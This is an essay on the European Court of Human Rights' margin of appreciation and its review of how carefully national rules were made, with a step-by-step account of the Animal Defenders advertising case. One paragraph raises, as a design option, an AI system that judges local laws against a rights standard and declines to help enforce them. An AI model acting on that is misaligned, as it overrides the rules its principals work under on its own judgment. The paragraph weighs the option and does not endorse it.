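# Deferring to national rules according to how carefully they were made: the European Court's review of law-making and its possible use by AI systems

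## Rights, restrictions and the latitude left to states

The European Convention on Human Rights (the Convention) is a treaty between the 46 member states of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental organisation separate from the European Union. Each state undertakes to secure the Convention's rights to everyone within its jurisdiction, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg (the Strasbourg Court) decides complaints that a state has failed to do so. People must try the remedies available in that state before they complain to the Court. If the Court finds a violation, its judgment binds the state, but the Court does not repeal or rewrite national law. The state works out how to comply, and a committee of all the member governments supervises it. A Grand Chamber of 17 judges hears the most important cases.

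Many complaints concern a rule that restricts a right, and the judges must decide how far to trust the national authorities' view that the restriction is justified. Since *Animal Defenders International v United Kingdom*, a 2013 judgment on political advertising, their trust has often depended partly on how carefully parliament and the national courts considered the right before restricting it.

### Absolute rights and rights that a state may limit

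Some Convention rights allow no exceptions. Article 3 prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and a government cannot defend a breach by pointing to terrorism, crime or any other danger. The parties can still argue about whether the treatment was severe enough to fall under the article. According to the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights' *Revised Draft Text for the Outcome Document* (2026), that depends on factors such as the treatment's length, its physical and mental effects, and in some cases the victim's sex, age and health. Article 3 also prohibits a state from sending people to a country where they face a real risk of such treatment.

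On 24 November 2026, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *A.R. and Others v. Poland* and *H.M.M. and Others v. Latvia* on the two states' removal of people to Belarus. It held unanimously that Latvia had violated the Article 3 rights of the children it removed and the relatives who accompanied them. It found no violation for the other adults in the Latvian case, who fell into neither of its two categories of vulnerability. In *The Chișinău Declaration*, Thym (2026) had predicted in June that the judgments would concern what Article 3 requires, not whether a state could justify interfering with it.

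The rights to private and family life (Article 8), freedom of religion (Article 9), freedom of expression (Article 10) and freedom of assembly and association (Article 11) work differently. Each article states the right and then the conditions on which a state may restrict it. The restriction must have a basis in law and pursue a recognised aim, such as public safety, the prevention of crime, or the protection of health, morals or other people's rights. It must also be "necessary in a democratic society", and most of the hard cases concern this condition.

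To decide whether a restriction is necessary, the Court asks whether it meets a pressing social need and is proportionate, meaning that its aim justifies it and it goes no further than the aim warrants. Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, notes that the national authorities must give "relevant and sufficient" reasons, including evidence for any facts they rely on (Sales (2025), in *The Past and the Future of the European Court of Human Rights*).

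*Dickson v United Kingdom* (2007), which Spielmann (2013) recounts in *Allowing the Right Margin*, a lecture he gave as the Court's president, shows how the test works. A prisoner serving a long sentence wanted artificial insemination so that he and his wife could have a child, because they feared that she would be too old by the time of his release. Government policy allowed this only in exceptional cases. The Court found the policy so restrictive that officials could not properly weigh the couple's interests in any individual case. It also found no evidence that anyone had weighed such interests in general when drawing up the policy. The United Kingdom had therefore violated Article 8, because it had not struck a fair balance either in individual cases or in the policy itself. This reasoning does not give every prisoner a right to insemination.

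### The margin of appreciation

In *Evans v United Kingdom* (2007), another case about assisted reproduction, the state won. Ms Evans had frozen embryos that were her only chance of bearing a child, but her former partner had withdrawn the consent that Parliament required for their use. The judges accepted that Parliament could have struck a balance more favourable to her, but held that the balance it chose was still within the range open to it.

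The margin of appreciation is the latitude the Court leaves a state in deciding how to limit or secure a Convention right. Its classic statement comes from *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976), a case about a book that English courts had judged obscene. The Court reasoned that national authorities are in constant contact with their own societies, and so are better placed than an international judge to say what public morals require there. But the Court kept the final assessment for itself. Spielmann stresses that the Court sets the margin and can find that a state has exceeded it.

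The margin applies the broader principle of subsidiarity, under which national authorities have the first responsibility for securing Convention rights and the Court supervises them. As Spielmann points out, *Handyside* makes the Court subsidiary to the national systems that safeguard human rights, not to the political will of the authorities.

Sales offers three grounds for giving states this latitude. Elected bodies have a claim to settle questions on which a society disagrees, national institutions know more about local circumstances, and the Court has to ration its attention. Its caseload is heavy, with 53,194 applications pending at the start of 2026, according to the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights.

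Protocol No. 15, an amending treaty in force since August 2021, added subsidiarity and the margin of appreciation to the Convention's preamble. It does not seem to have led judges to mention them more often. In its *CDDH Report on the First Effects of Protocol No. 15* (2025), the Council of Europe's Steering Committee for Human Rights examined 26,775 judgments from 2000 to 2024 and found explicit references in about 3,776. The references peaked in 2014 and 2015 and declined noticeably from 2020. The committee suggests that judges may now apply the principles without naming them, though a count of explicit references cannot confirm this.

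The latitude left to a state affects how strong a reason the Court requires and who must supply it. On social and economic policy, the Court generally accepts a legislature's view of the public interest unless it is "manifestly without reasonable foundation", and few laws fail that test. Where a state treats people differently because of their sex or sexual orientation, the government must give "particularly serious reasons". An intermediate case arises when national courts have already balanced two rights using the Court's own criteria. The Court then needs "strong reasons" to substitute its view for theirs.

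This approach suits rights that a state may limit but fits badly with absolute ones. The distinction matters for the Chișinău Declaration of May 2026, a political statement on migration in which the member states encouraged one another to develop domestic frameworks for applying the Convention. Thym thinks this might work for Article 8, where the balancing test leaves room for national solutions. He calls the idea misplaced for Article 3 because, although national authorities may assess the facts, the Court has to define inhuman treatment in the same way for everyone. *The Chisinau Declaration on the ECHR and Migration* (Gauci, 2026) reports a related worry from a panel of lawyers and officials that the declaration lets states use the margin of appreciation to block outside scrutiny.

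### What widens and narrows the latitude

The Court's judgments, and Spielmann's and Sales's accounts of them, show a fairly stable list of considerations that affect the width of the margin, though the Court has no fixed formula for setting it.

| Factor | Usual effect on latitude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of the right to the person | Narrower where a central part of someone's identity or existence is at stake | *Dickson v UK*, on the chance to become a parent |
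| Value of the activity to democracy | Narrower for the press and for political debate | *Goodwin v UK* (1996), on a journalist's sources |
| Ground of unequal treatment | Narrower for sex and sexual orientation | *X v Austria*, on adoption by same-sex couples |
| European consensus | Narrower where states largely agree, wider where they do not | *Kiyutin v Russia*, on a foreigner living with HIV |
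| Moral or religious sensitivity | Wider | *Wingrove v UK*, on a film the authorities considered blasphemous |
| Social and economic policy | Wider | *Stec v UK*, on social security |
| Conflict between Convention rights | Usually wider | *Odièvre v France*, on a mother's anonymity and her child's wish to know her origins |
| Quality of the decision-making | Wider if the authorities weighed the right, narrower if nobody did | *Shindler v UK* and *Hirst v UK (No 2)*, both on voting |

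The factors often conflict. In *Konstantin Markin v Russia*, a serviceman complained that only women in the armed forces could take parental leave. The Court accepted that states have wide latitude in organising their armies, but it still required particularly serious reasons because the rule discriminated by sex, and it rejected all the reasons Russia gave.

European consensus is the least predictable item in the table. In *A, B and C v Ireland*, most European states allowed abortion more freely than Ireland did, yet the Court left Ireland broad latitude because states did not agree on the status of the embryo. Six judges dissented, objecting that this departed from the Court's established method. By contrast, in *Christine Goodwin v United Kingdom* (2002), the Court ruled for a transsexual woman without a firm European consensus, relying on an international trend towards legal recognition.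 *Shaping Rights through European Consensus or Trend* finds that a consensus or trend helped to shape the right itself in only about 27 of 424 Grand Chamber judgments on the merits over twenty-five years. That figure does not measure how often a lack of consensus has helped a state to win.

The last row of the table concerns how the authorities reached their decision, while the others concern the subject of the case. Spielmann traces this factor to the word "appreciation", which implies that somebody assessed the interests at stake. In *Shindler* the Court upheld a rule that took the vote from British citizens after fifteen years abroad. A parliamentary committee had examined the question twice, and Parliament had debated it several times. In *Hirst* the Court ruled against a blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners, after finding no evidence that Parliament had ever weighed the competing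 interests.

Lawyers disagree about where such findings enter the analysis. Sales reads *Hirst* as a case in which the latitude narrowed because nobody in the United Kingdom had done the weighing, while Spielmann describes the latitude as wide and the ban as falling outside it anyway. *Procedural Rationality Review after Animal Defenders International* (2019) finds the same ambiguity across the case law and recommends that the Court decide how wide the latitude is on other grounds before it looks at the process. If good process widens the latitude, a thorough debate can soften the Court's scrutiny of a rule it would otherwise examine closely. Under the recommended approach, the debate counts only as part of the case for the rule.

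### Fair procedures, substantive review and procedural rationality review

The Convention also contains procedural rights. Article 6 guarantees a fair trial and Article 13 an effective remedy. Since the 1990s the Court has also held that the right to life and the prohibition of torture require a state to investigate credible claims that officials violated them. A state that fails in one of these duties violates the Convention even if the eventual outcome is defensible.

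In substantive review, the judges weigh the competing interests themselves. In the Dicksons' case, they would ask whether the policy's benefits were worth the couple probably losing any chance to have a child together.

In procedural rationality review, which many writers call process-based review, the Court answers that same substantive question partly by looking at how the national authorities reached their own answer. De Londras (2024), in *Process-based review in the 'age of subsidiarity'*, describes the Court as asking whether the authorities made the decision properly, and then using the answer to help judge whether they breached the right. In the Dicksons' case, the absence of any real weighing mattered because it helped to show that the state had violated their right to respect for their family life, not because they had a separate right to a well-considered prison policy.

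Huijbers (2021), in the introduction to *Process-based Fundamental Rights Review*, suggests that this kind of review may continue the Court's older concern with procedure. De Londras accepts some continuity but thinks process now serves a different purpose. Her view is more useful for applying the test because it explains why a poorly debated law can be upheld if its content is plainly acceptable, and why a long debate is not always enough to save a law. In *Shindler* the Court called parliamentary scrutiny relevant to proportionality but not necessarily decisive. Huijbers and de Londras both find the method mainly in cases under Articles 8 to 11 and the right to property, where the Convention lets a state justify a restriction.

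In borderline cases, procedural and substantive review are hard to tell apart. In 2024 the Court held, in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v Switzerland*, that Switzerland had breached Article 8 by failing to put in place an adequate framework for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Sales sees a strong procedural element in the ruling, because the judges faulted the state for legislation that was inconsistent with its commitments and did not prescribe particular measures. But finding that legislation cannot deliver a promised cut also involves judging its content, so readers cannot rely on the label "procedural" to know what a court examined.

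Developers of an AI system used in many countries face a similar choice. The system operates under the rules of dozens of legislatures, and some of those rules restrict what people may say, read or do in private. Developers could have it follow every valid local rule, which is close to what proposals for law-following AI recommend. They could have it test each rule's content against a standard of rights and decline to help enforce those that fail. Or they could have it consider how each rule was made, and defer more readily where a legislature and courts had weighed the right with care. The Strasbourg Court does something like the third under a treaty that 46 states agreed to. AI developers have no such mandate, and would need some other reason for thinking that how a country makes its rules should affect whether an AI system follows them.

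## Why the making of a rule should affect deference to it

In *S.A.S. v France* (2014), the Grand Chamber upheld a French ban on covering one's face in public, which a Muslim woman who wore the full veil had challenged. It explained its restraint by saying that national authorities have direct democratic legitimation and are better placed than an international court to assess local needs. These reasons are separate, because unelected officials can know more about local needs than an elected parliament does. Zysset's *A Culture of Justification or a Culture of Presumption* distinguishes them as democratic and epistemic grounds for deference. Judges and scholars have added two more: deferring to careful law-making may encourage more of it, and a distant court with a heavy caseload should supervise national decisions instead of remaking them.

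In many cases all four reasons support the same result. When they conflict, the judge's choice among them may decide the case.

### Careful process as evidence

A restriction is more likely to be proportionate if its drafters gathered facts, heard the people it would affect and considered milder alternatives. A judge who cannot easily tell whether a rule's content is justified can therefore use the way it was made as evidence. Anyone who has to decide how far to trust a rule could use the same reasoning, because it does not depend on the Convention.

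Invented figures can illustrate how much evidence about the law-making process might change a judge's estimate that a restriction is proportionate. Suppose that 60 of every 100 restrictions that come before a court are proportionate. A judge who knows nothing about the process would put the chance at 0.6. Suppose also that legislatures deliberated carefully over 80% of the proportionate restrictions and 30% of the disproportionate ones, or 48 and 12 restrictions respectively. If the judge finds a careful process, the chance that the restriction is proportionate rises to 48 in 60, or 0.8. If she finds no careful process, the chance falls to 0.3, because 12 of the remaining 40 restrictions are proportionate.

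Now suppose that states learn what judges look for and begin to hold debates that have no real chance of changing the decision, so that 70% of disproportionate restrictions come with a process that looks careful.

| Illustration | Chance that the rule is proportionate if the judge sees a careful process | Chance if she sees none |
|---|---|---|
| Careful process in 30% of disproportionate cases | 48 of 60, or 0.80 | 12 of 40, or 0.30 |
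| Staging raises that to 70% | 48 of 76, or about 0.63 | 12 of 24, or 0.50 |

With this much staging, a good record barely changes the judge's starting estimate of 0.6. The record's value as evidence depends on how much more often careful process accompanies good rules than bad ones, and judges who reward a good record may be closing that gap.

The judge's initial estimate also matters. If a rule looks excessive on its face and she gives it only a 0.2 chance of being proportionate, a careful process raises that to 0.4, even on the original figures without staging, so she should still think it more likely than not that the rule goes too far. How high the chance must be before she defers depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

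Nobody can look up the real percentages, because that would require an independent way of knowing which restrictions are proportionate. Kleinlein's *The Procedural Approach of the European Court of Human Rights* defends the method but claims only that good process can make a good outcome more likely. This is a reason for a judge to take process into account, but it does not establish how much weight process should get.

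### The authority to settle disagreements

Waldron's *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) gives a reason for deferring to legislatures that does not depend on their reaching better answers. He compares a legislature's authority to that of a parent on a bus, who has the right to decide whether to discipline her child even if another passenger, who has no such right, would probably decide better.

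People who take rights seriously still disagree about abortion, hate speech and campaign spending, and a society needs some way to settle these disputes. Waldron imagines a citizen on the losing side who asks why these people should decide, and why they did not give more weight to the views of those who agree with her. A legislature can reply that she had an equal vote in choosing its members and that majority voting gives every view equal weight. Supreme court judges also decide by majority, but they cannot give her this reply because they are not representatives.

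Someone might defend voting among judges with Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if the members of a group are on average right more than half the time, a majority of them will be right more often than the average member, and the advantage grows with the size of the group. Waldron points out that the same argument applies to voting in a legislature, which has hundreds of members.

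He argues against courts that can refuse to apply a statute, a power the Strasbourg Court does not have. But he also thinks there is value in a society settling such disagreements within its own political system, without an answer imposed from outside. That point applies more directly to an international court than to a national one, although the member states chose to accept the Court's jurisdiction.

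Waldron's argument depends on reasonably well-functioning democratic institutions and courts, a general commitment to rights, and good-faith disagreement about what those rights require. He accepts that the case for legislatures may fail when a minority faces prejudice and shares too few interests with other groups to form alliances. Here he draws on the American constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who argued in *Toward a Representation-reinforcing Mode of Judicial Review* (1978) that courts should concentrate on guarding the democratic process by keeping the channels of political change open and protecting minorities whom the majority shuts out. On this view, parliament decides what a right requires, and judges check that everyone affected had a fair chance to take part.

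Doerfler and Moyn (2022) reject both halves of Ely's theory, partly because they think democracy and ideology cannot be separated. If they are right, a judge who decides whether a consultation was inclusive enough also takes a political position, though a less visible one than if she had ruled on the law's content.

Fallon (2008) replies to Waldron by distinguishing errors that underprotect a right from errors that overprotect it. If underprotection is usually worse, it makes sense to let either parliament or the courts block a law that threatens a right. Waldron had already noted that a court can violate rights by striking down a law meant to protect them. Fallon's reply is weakest where two Convention rights conflict, because more protection for one then means less for the other.

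On this argument, authority comes from the vote much more than from the quality of a particular debate. A parliament that generally works well does not lose its authority because it discussed one bill badly. In *Hirst*, the prisoner voting case, five dissenting judges objected that it was not for the Court to prescribe how national legislatures do their work. Sales tries to connect authority with quality by adapting a formula of the political theorist Jan-Werner Müller, in which the majority gets its way after the minority have had their say. In Sales's version, the Court accepts that the majority gets its way once it has considered the Convention rights in play. But that adds a requirement, because a parliament can hear the minority out without discussing the Convention.

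Even a direct vote does not always secure the Court's deference. The gap in Swiss climate law that the Court condemned in *KlimaSeniorinnen* came largely from a 2021 referendum, in which voters rejected a plan to halve emissions from their 1990 level by 2030. If votes give a decision authority, it is hard to think of one with a stronger claim to it. Sales explains that the Swiss government had accepted during the case that voters rejected the proposed means and not the goal, so the state's commitment to cut emissions still stood.

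### Encouraging parliaments to take rights seriously

In *The Future of the European Court of Human Rights* (2018), Robert Spano, then a judge of the Court and later its president, divided the Court's history into two periods. For about the first forty years, the Court established the substance of the rights. In the second period, which he called the "procedural embedding phase", it has tried to get national authorities to engage with the Convention themselves. As Sales describes the incentive, a state can "buy" more room for its own decisions by applying the Court's case law. Kleinlein, citing the legal scholars Janneke Gerards and Eva Brems, thinks states may respond by basing their rules on better evidence.

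Rewarding careful law-making is a weak incentive on its own. A government's incentive should depend on how differently the Court treats a rule with a good record and the same rule without one. Kleinlein finds that the Court looks at procedure particularly in cases where states already have wide latitude. A state that would probably win anyway has little reason to hold a more careful debate unless the lack of one could make it lose.

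Yet the Court seldom imposes that penalty. Kleinlein lists five judgments in which it counted a lack of parliamentary deliberation against the state, and gives fourteen examples in which it counted debate in the state's favour. Part of the imbalance may be innocent, since governments publicise good records and keep quiet about bad ones. But the argument from evidence does not support the imbalance, since in the illustration above a missing process lowered the chance by more than a careful one raised it.

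Mistaken penalties may also do less lasting harm than mistaken rewards. If the Court faults a sound rule because nobody debated it, parliament can debate the rule and pass it again. Sales sees this as a general advantage of criticising process, since the court does not permanently rule out the measure. If the Court upholds an excessive rule because parliament debated it well, the person who complained loses her case and has to live with the rule for the sake of an incentive meant to improve future laws.

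States may also resist. Kleinlein calls the strategy bold because changing how a country makes its laws is harder than changing a single law, and the Court's criticism of national procedures provoked fierce reactions in Russia and the United Kingdom. Waldron raises the opposite worry, that judicial review makes legislators careless. He has heard speculation that American legislatures neglect rights because they know the courts will step in, though he does not know how true this is. He also admires the British Parliament's 1960s debates on abortion, homosexuality and capital punishment, which took place without any court offering Parliament extra latitude in return.

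### Supervising instead of deciding again

Sales treats his three grounds for the margin of appreciation as separate axes. Two of them, democratic decision-making and local knowledge, correspond to the arguments from authority and evidence. *Draon v France* illustrates the first, since the Court gave special weight to the national policy-maker on a question about which opinions in a democracy may reasonably differ. Child-care cases illustrate the second, since the Court respects officials' assessment of complicated facts when they decide whether to take a child into care.

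On the axis concerned with the Court's time, deference divides the work between the Court and national courts. Sales thinks this axis has become more important because the case law is now mature enough for national courts to apply. For example, when a national court has already weighed privacy against free expression using the Court's criteria, the Strasbourg judges can check its work without repeating it.

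A heavy caseload cannot by itself explain why the Court should defer more to carefully made rules, since the Court would save even more time by deferring to every rule. Supervision makes sense only if somebody else has done the main work of protecting rights. The European Court of Human Rights (2024) told national judges that subsidiarity presupposes that they act as "faithful guardians of Convention rights" before it defers to them.

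The division of labour works better for courts than for parliaments. Kleinlein finds no general doctrine for evaluating parliamentary debates, and the Court would have to read records from dozens of legislatures with different procedures. That could take longer than weighing the restriction. De Londras observes that process-based review moves some decision-making towards Strasbourg as well as to national authorities. When the Court assesses how a parliament made a law, it exercises a power it would not need if it looked only at the law.

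A less principled explanation of this development, which Cumper and Lewis describe in *Uncertainty, Irony and Subsidiarity*, is that the Court is retreating under pressure from governments that accuse it of overreach. This may be true, but it concerns the Court's motives and gives no reason why process ought to count. It also fits some cases badly. Kleinlein notes that in the British voting cases, the Court responded to criticism of its own democratic legitimacy by criticising the United Kingdom's democratic procedures.

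### When the reasons conflict

Cumper and Lewis imagine two states with identical bans. Xland debated its ban at length. Yland's ban dates from the early twentieth century, and its parliament has never considered whether the ban fits modern human rights standards. Under process-based review, Xland is more likely than Yland to succeed in defending its ban.

The argument from evidence does not easily justify that difference. If conditions in the two countries are alike, whatever Xland's parliament learned about the ban is also evidence about Yland's. The incentive argument justifies it easily, because Yland's parliament has neglected its job and a defeat might prompt it to act. Under the division-of-labour argument, the Court would have to do the work that Yland's institutions left undone, but it might then find both bans proportionate. The argument from authority supports Yland to some extent,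 since its voters could have elected a parliament to repeal the ban, although they may never have been asked about it.

Other cases divide the reasons differently. The table shows how strongly each one supports deference.

| Situation | Evidence | Democratic authority | Incentive | Division of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts investigate thoroughly and a minister issues the rule without a vote | Strong | Weak | Strong for better inquiry, weak for better parliaments | Strong if they applied the Court's criteria |
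| A fairly elected parliament votes after a poor debate | Weak | Strong | Supports a penalty | Weak |
| Parliament stages a debate after its leaders have settled the matter | Weak | Strong if members could vote freely | Supports a penalty if the judge detects the staging | Weak |
| Parliament debates at length but ignores an isolated minority | Weaker than the length suggests | Weak | Supports a penalty | Weak on the minority's interests |

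A judge can often decide whether evidence or authority matters more by asking what the parties disagree about. If they dispute whether a ban reduces some harm, the quality of the inquiry matters and a vote settles little. If they agree on the facts but disagree about how much freedom to give up for a given benefit, more research may not help, and there is a better case for settling the matter by a fair vote. Most disputes involve both kinds of disagreement, so the judge has to separate them before she can say what the law-making process contributes to resolving each.

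### Does the method turn a duty into a presumption?

Zysset's more basic objection draws on the constitutional scholars Moshe Cohen-Eliya and Iddo Porat, who distinguish a culture of authority, in which a decision is legitimate because the right body made it, from a culture of justification, in which it is legitimate only if the reasons for it are good enough. Proportionality belongs to the culture of justification because it requires the state to give its reasons and a court to weigh them.

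Zysset connects this with the philosopher Rainer Forst's "right to justification", a person's right not to be subject to norms that nobody can justify to her. When the Court relies on good process instead of its own weighing, it replaces the state's duty to justify a restriction with a presumption that the national majority has already justified it to the people it affects.

The probability example supports this objection. A 0.8 chance that a rule is not excessive gives the judge some reason to trust it, but it does not justify the restriction to the applicant, and one in five such rules is still excessive. A careful parliament can also act on a reason that should not count. Zysset cites the legal scholar Mattias Kumm, who thinks proportionality should exclude reasons such as the belief that homosexuality is a sin. Months of debate and wide consultation would not make that belief an acceptable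 ground for restricting someone's rights. Zysset complains that in *S.A.S.* the Court gave France latitude without asking whether the ban imposed one particular idea of how people should live together.

Kleinlein gives the best reply, comparing the method with the Court's earlier practice. The Court has long given states a margin of appreciation, on the assumption that their institutions were working properly and listening to the people affected. In process-based review, the Court makes that assumption explicit and checks it. Zysset treats the older margin as a form of authority, so by his own account the Court was not consistently demanding full justification earlier. The Court also usually defers only in part, and still makes some assessment of its own. Zysset accepts that procedural and substantive review can go together. He also accepts that attention to process might improve justification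 within states, but regards that as an open empirical question.

This reply is convincing where the Court already gave states wide latitude, because the state must now show something it previously did not have to. It is much weaker where the Court used to weigh a restriction closely and now relies on the record instead, because the applicant loses an examination she would once have received. Kleinlein concedes that anyone who insists on reading the Convention through its underlying moral principles will see every form of deference as a retreat.

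The reply also requires the Court to decide some questions itself. According to Sales, it already assesses for itself whether the quality of a national law is satisfactory, and a state that interferes directly with the core of an especially important right may lose latitude whatever else is in its favour. Kumm's example suggests that the Court should also decide for itself whether the state's reason can count at all. A careful record could then help the Court decide how much weight an acceptable reason deserves, but the Court would still have to explain to the applicant in its judgment why that reason justified restricting her right.

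## The Animal Defenders case, step by step

The European Court of Human Rights gave this method its modern form in *Animal Defenders International v. The United Kingdom* (2013), a case that began with a twenty-second television advertisement. Animal Defenders International, a campaign group based in London, prepared the advertisement in 2005 for a campaign called "My Mate's a Primate". According to the judgment, it opened with an animal's cage, in which a girl in chains emerged from the shadows. Viewers read on the screen that a chimpanzee has the mental age of a four-year-old and that people still cage and abuse chimpanzees for entertainment. In the last shot, a chimpanzee had taken the girl's place.

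The Broadcast Advertising Clearance Centre, an industry body that checked advertisements before transmission, refused to clear Animal Defenders International's advertisement because the group's aims were mainly political. According to the High Court's judgment in *Animal Defenders International v Secretary of State for Culture Media & Sport* (2006), the centre found the content acceptable and did not suspect the group's intentions.

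Section 321 of the Communications Act 2003 bans television and radio advertisements that come from a wholly or mainly political body, have a political aim, or have a connection with an industrial dispute. "Political" extends well beyond parties and elections, and includes trying to change the law in any country or to influence public opinion on a matter of controversy in the United Kingdom. The ban applies all year round. The Act exempts the government's public service announcements, and it requires certain broadcasters to give political parties free airtime.

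Animal Defenders accepted that the ban had a legitimate aim, which was to stop wealthy interests from buying influence over public debate, and that a ban was necessary before elections. It disputed only whether a democratic society needed to keep social advocacy groups' advertisements off the air at other times.

### The Swiss and Norwegian precedents

The group relied heavily on the European Court of Human Rights' 2001 judgment in *VgT Verein gegen Tierfabriken v. Switzerland*. A Swiss animal protection association had made a television commercial in response to the meat industry's. The commercial contrasted a sow building a shelter for her piglets with pigs gnawing the bars of their pens, and urged viewers to eat less meat. The company that sold advertising time on Swiss national television rejected the commercial as political, and the Swiss courts upheld the refusal under a statutory ban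 much like the British one.

Seven judges unanimously found a violation of Article 10. They gave Switzerland less latitude because the association was taking part in a debate of general interest. They doubted that the ban met a pressing need, since it covered broadcasting but not the press. The Swiss authorities had also defended the ban in general terms without showing why their reasons applied to this association, which nobody had described as rich or powerful. The judges accepted, however, that a ban on political advertising might sometimes be compatible with the Convention.

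In *Murphy v Ireland* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a ban on religious advertising, partly because officials would have struggled to sort fairly between acceptable and unacceptable religious messages. The British government wanted the Court to treat bans on political advertising the same way, so it intervened in *TV Vest AS and Rogaland Pensjonistparti v. Norway* (2008) and asked the judges to confine *VgT* to its facts or depart from its reasoning.

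Norway's regulator had fined a local television station for showing three short advertisements for a pensioners' party that won 1.3% of the national vote in that year's local and regional elections. The Court accepted that, because European states took different approaches, Norway should have somewhat more latitude than it usually allows for limits on political speech, but it again unanimously found a violation. The party was the kind of group the ban was meant to protect, yet television programmes hardly mentioned it, so it could reach television viewers only through paid advertising. The Court also rejected the argument, which the British and Irish governments supported, that there was no workable alternative to a blanket ban.

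### The legislative record

Britain first allowed commercial television in 1954 and has banned political advertising on it ever since. The review that later impressed the Grand Chamber began with the Committee on Standards in Public Life (the Neill Committee), which reported on party funding in October 1998. Its members had visited Canada, Germany, Ireland, Sweden and the United States. They recommended keeping the ban because it held down the cost of elections and made parties less dependent on rich donors. They also warned that advertisers might use the internet to get round it.

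In December 2000 the government published a White Paper, a statement of planned legislation, proposing to keep the ban. The European Court delivered its *VgT* judgment during the consultation that followed. From then on, those examining the ban had to ask whether it could survive a challenge in Strasbourg.

The government published a draft Bill in May 2002 and consulted on it for three months. In the explanatory notes, it admitted that *VgT* had cast some doubt on the ban. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks bills against human rights standards, took evidence from Eric Barendt, a professor of media law. He called it "monstrous and unjustifiable" to stop a group such as Amnesty from paying for a short commercial, and he saw no sense in letting car makers advertise while barring groups that argued the opposite case. He proposed limiting the number of advertising slots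 that anyone could buy.

In its report that July, the committee supported the aim of the ban and thought a narrower one would be very hard to draft, since Parliament can cap a registered party's spending but cannot easily cap spending on a "political viewpoint". But it also concluded that a total ban was likely to be held incompatible with Article 10, and asked the government to look for restrictions that would be workable and compatible. A second parliamentary committee, set up to examine the draft Bill, supported the principles behind the ban and asked for a version less open to challenge.

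Two specialist bodies favoured keeping the ban. The Independent Television Commission, which then regulated commercial television, predicted that any compromise would soon fail because parties and single-issue campaigns could create front organisations. The Electoral Commission thought the British system would survive scrutiny, at least if the free party broadcasts remained robust. Campaign groups get no free broadcasts, so that condition does little to help them.

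The government introduced the Bill in November 2002 with the ban intact. Under section 19 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a minister must tell Parliament either that a bill is compatible with Convention rights, or that he or she cannot say so but wants Parliament to proceed anyway. The minister made the second statement solely because of the advertising ban. No minister had done so before. The Secretary of State told the House of Commons that the government did not believe the ban was incompatible, would defend it vigorously in court, and would seek to amend the law if it lost in Strasbourg.

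Ministers also set out the main alternative they had considered. It would have banned all advertising by parties, and all political advertising around elections and referendums, but allowed the rest under rules on labelling, airtime and the share of a broadcaster's advertising revenue. They rejected it because it would be very difficult to run and would let a substantial amount of political advertising on air. The second reason assumes the point in dispute, since critics of the total ban wanted some political advertising on air.

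In December 2002 the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked the government for a fuller explanation and published its regret that the government had not said why it had rejected a narrower ban. The government replied with a detailed note summarising its legal advice, including counsel's view that the reasoning in *VgT* was unconvincing. In February 2003 the committee accepted the government's course as legitimate. It thought the government had a reasonable chance of winning in court and good reasons for preferring the full ban in the meantime, particularly because a workable compromise would be hard to produce. Parliament passed the Act in July 2003 without a dissenting vote.

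### The national courts

Animal Defenders asked the High Court for a declaration of incompatibility, which states that a statute breaches the Convention but does not invalidate it. Lord Justice Auld and Mr Justice Ouseley refused in December 2006. Auld thought courts were poorly equipped to assess alternatives such as spending caps or advertising quotas, but that this difficulty would not justify a ban that went further than its purpose required. He also questioned how long broadcasting would remain uniquely powerful as the internet grew.

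Ouseley gave great weight to Parliament's view because Parliament had known of Barendt's opposition and the Joint Committee's reservations. He thought its decision could count as evidence that the ban was necessary, since politicians deal daily with groups that want to influence voters. Alternatively, he thought it could count as a judgment on a subject where Parliament deserves wider discretion. He did not need to choose between these arguments, the first from evidence and the second from authority, because both led him to uphold the ban.

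The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, unanimously dismissed the group's appeal in March 2008. Lord Bingham accepted that a restriction on political speech required strong justification and that the margin was therefore small, but he still gave Parliament's judgment great weight. He reasoned that elected politicians should be especially sensitive to what protects democracy, and that Parliament had thought the ban important enough to accept a legal risk. He also said that any general rule has to draw a line that leaves some hard cases on the wrong side. He saw no need to explore narrower schemes in detail.

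Baroness Hale pointed to the vast sums spent on political advertising in the United States and described the case as one of balancing free expression against voter equality. Lord Scott agreed with the result but thought the ban's "remarkable" width might violate Article 10 in other cases, for instance if it stopped a political body from broadcasting a neutral advertisement.

### The Grand Chamber's method

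The Grand Chamber heard the case in March 2012 and gave judgment on 22 April 2013. It started from the principle that Article 10 leaves states little room to restrict debate on matters of public interest, which include the protection of animals. It also regarded a campaign group that raises such matters as a public watchdog, much like the press.

The Court then classified the ban as a general measure, a rule that applies to defined situations regardless of the facts of each case. Both sides accepted that a state could regulate political advertising with such a rule and disagreed only about its breadth. The Court drew its method from earlier cases about general measures, including *Hatton*, on night flights at Heathrow, and *Hirst*, on prisoner voting.

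| What the Court examined | Paragraphs | Its question | Its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative choices | 106–112 | Did the legislature strike a balance within its latitude? | The aim could justify regulation, so the issue was whether this ban went too far |
| Quality of review | 113–116 | How carefully did Parliament and the national courts examine the need for the ban? | Exceptionally carefully, which deserved considerable weight |
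| Scope | 117–121 | Does the ban go beyond the problem it addresses? | No, it covers only paid political advertising on television and radio |
| Risk of abuse and arbitrariness | 108, 122 | What might happen under a narrower ban? | The government could reasonably fear front groups and endless disputes |
| European consensus | 123 | Do European states regulate such advertising in a similar way? | No, which widened the latitude |
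| Impact on the applicant | 109, 124 | Does the harm to this group outweigh the general reasons for the ban? | No, because it could still use other media |

Paragraph 109 links the first and last rows by holding that the more convincing the general reasons for a measure are, the less its effect on the particular applicant matters to the Court. Switzerland had lost *VgT* largely because its general reasons did not fit the applicant association. Under the 2013 method, the United Kingdom did not have to show that Animal Defenders was rich or threatened anyone's equality.

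The Court also changed its view of bans that cover only broadcasting. In 2001 it had taken that limit as a sign that the need for a ban was not especially pressing, but in 2013 it treated the same limit as evidence that Parliament had interfered with speech as little as it could.

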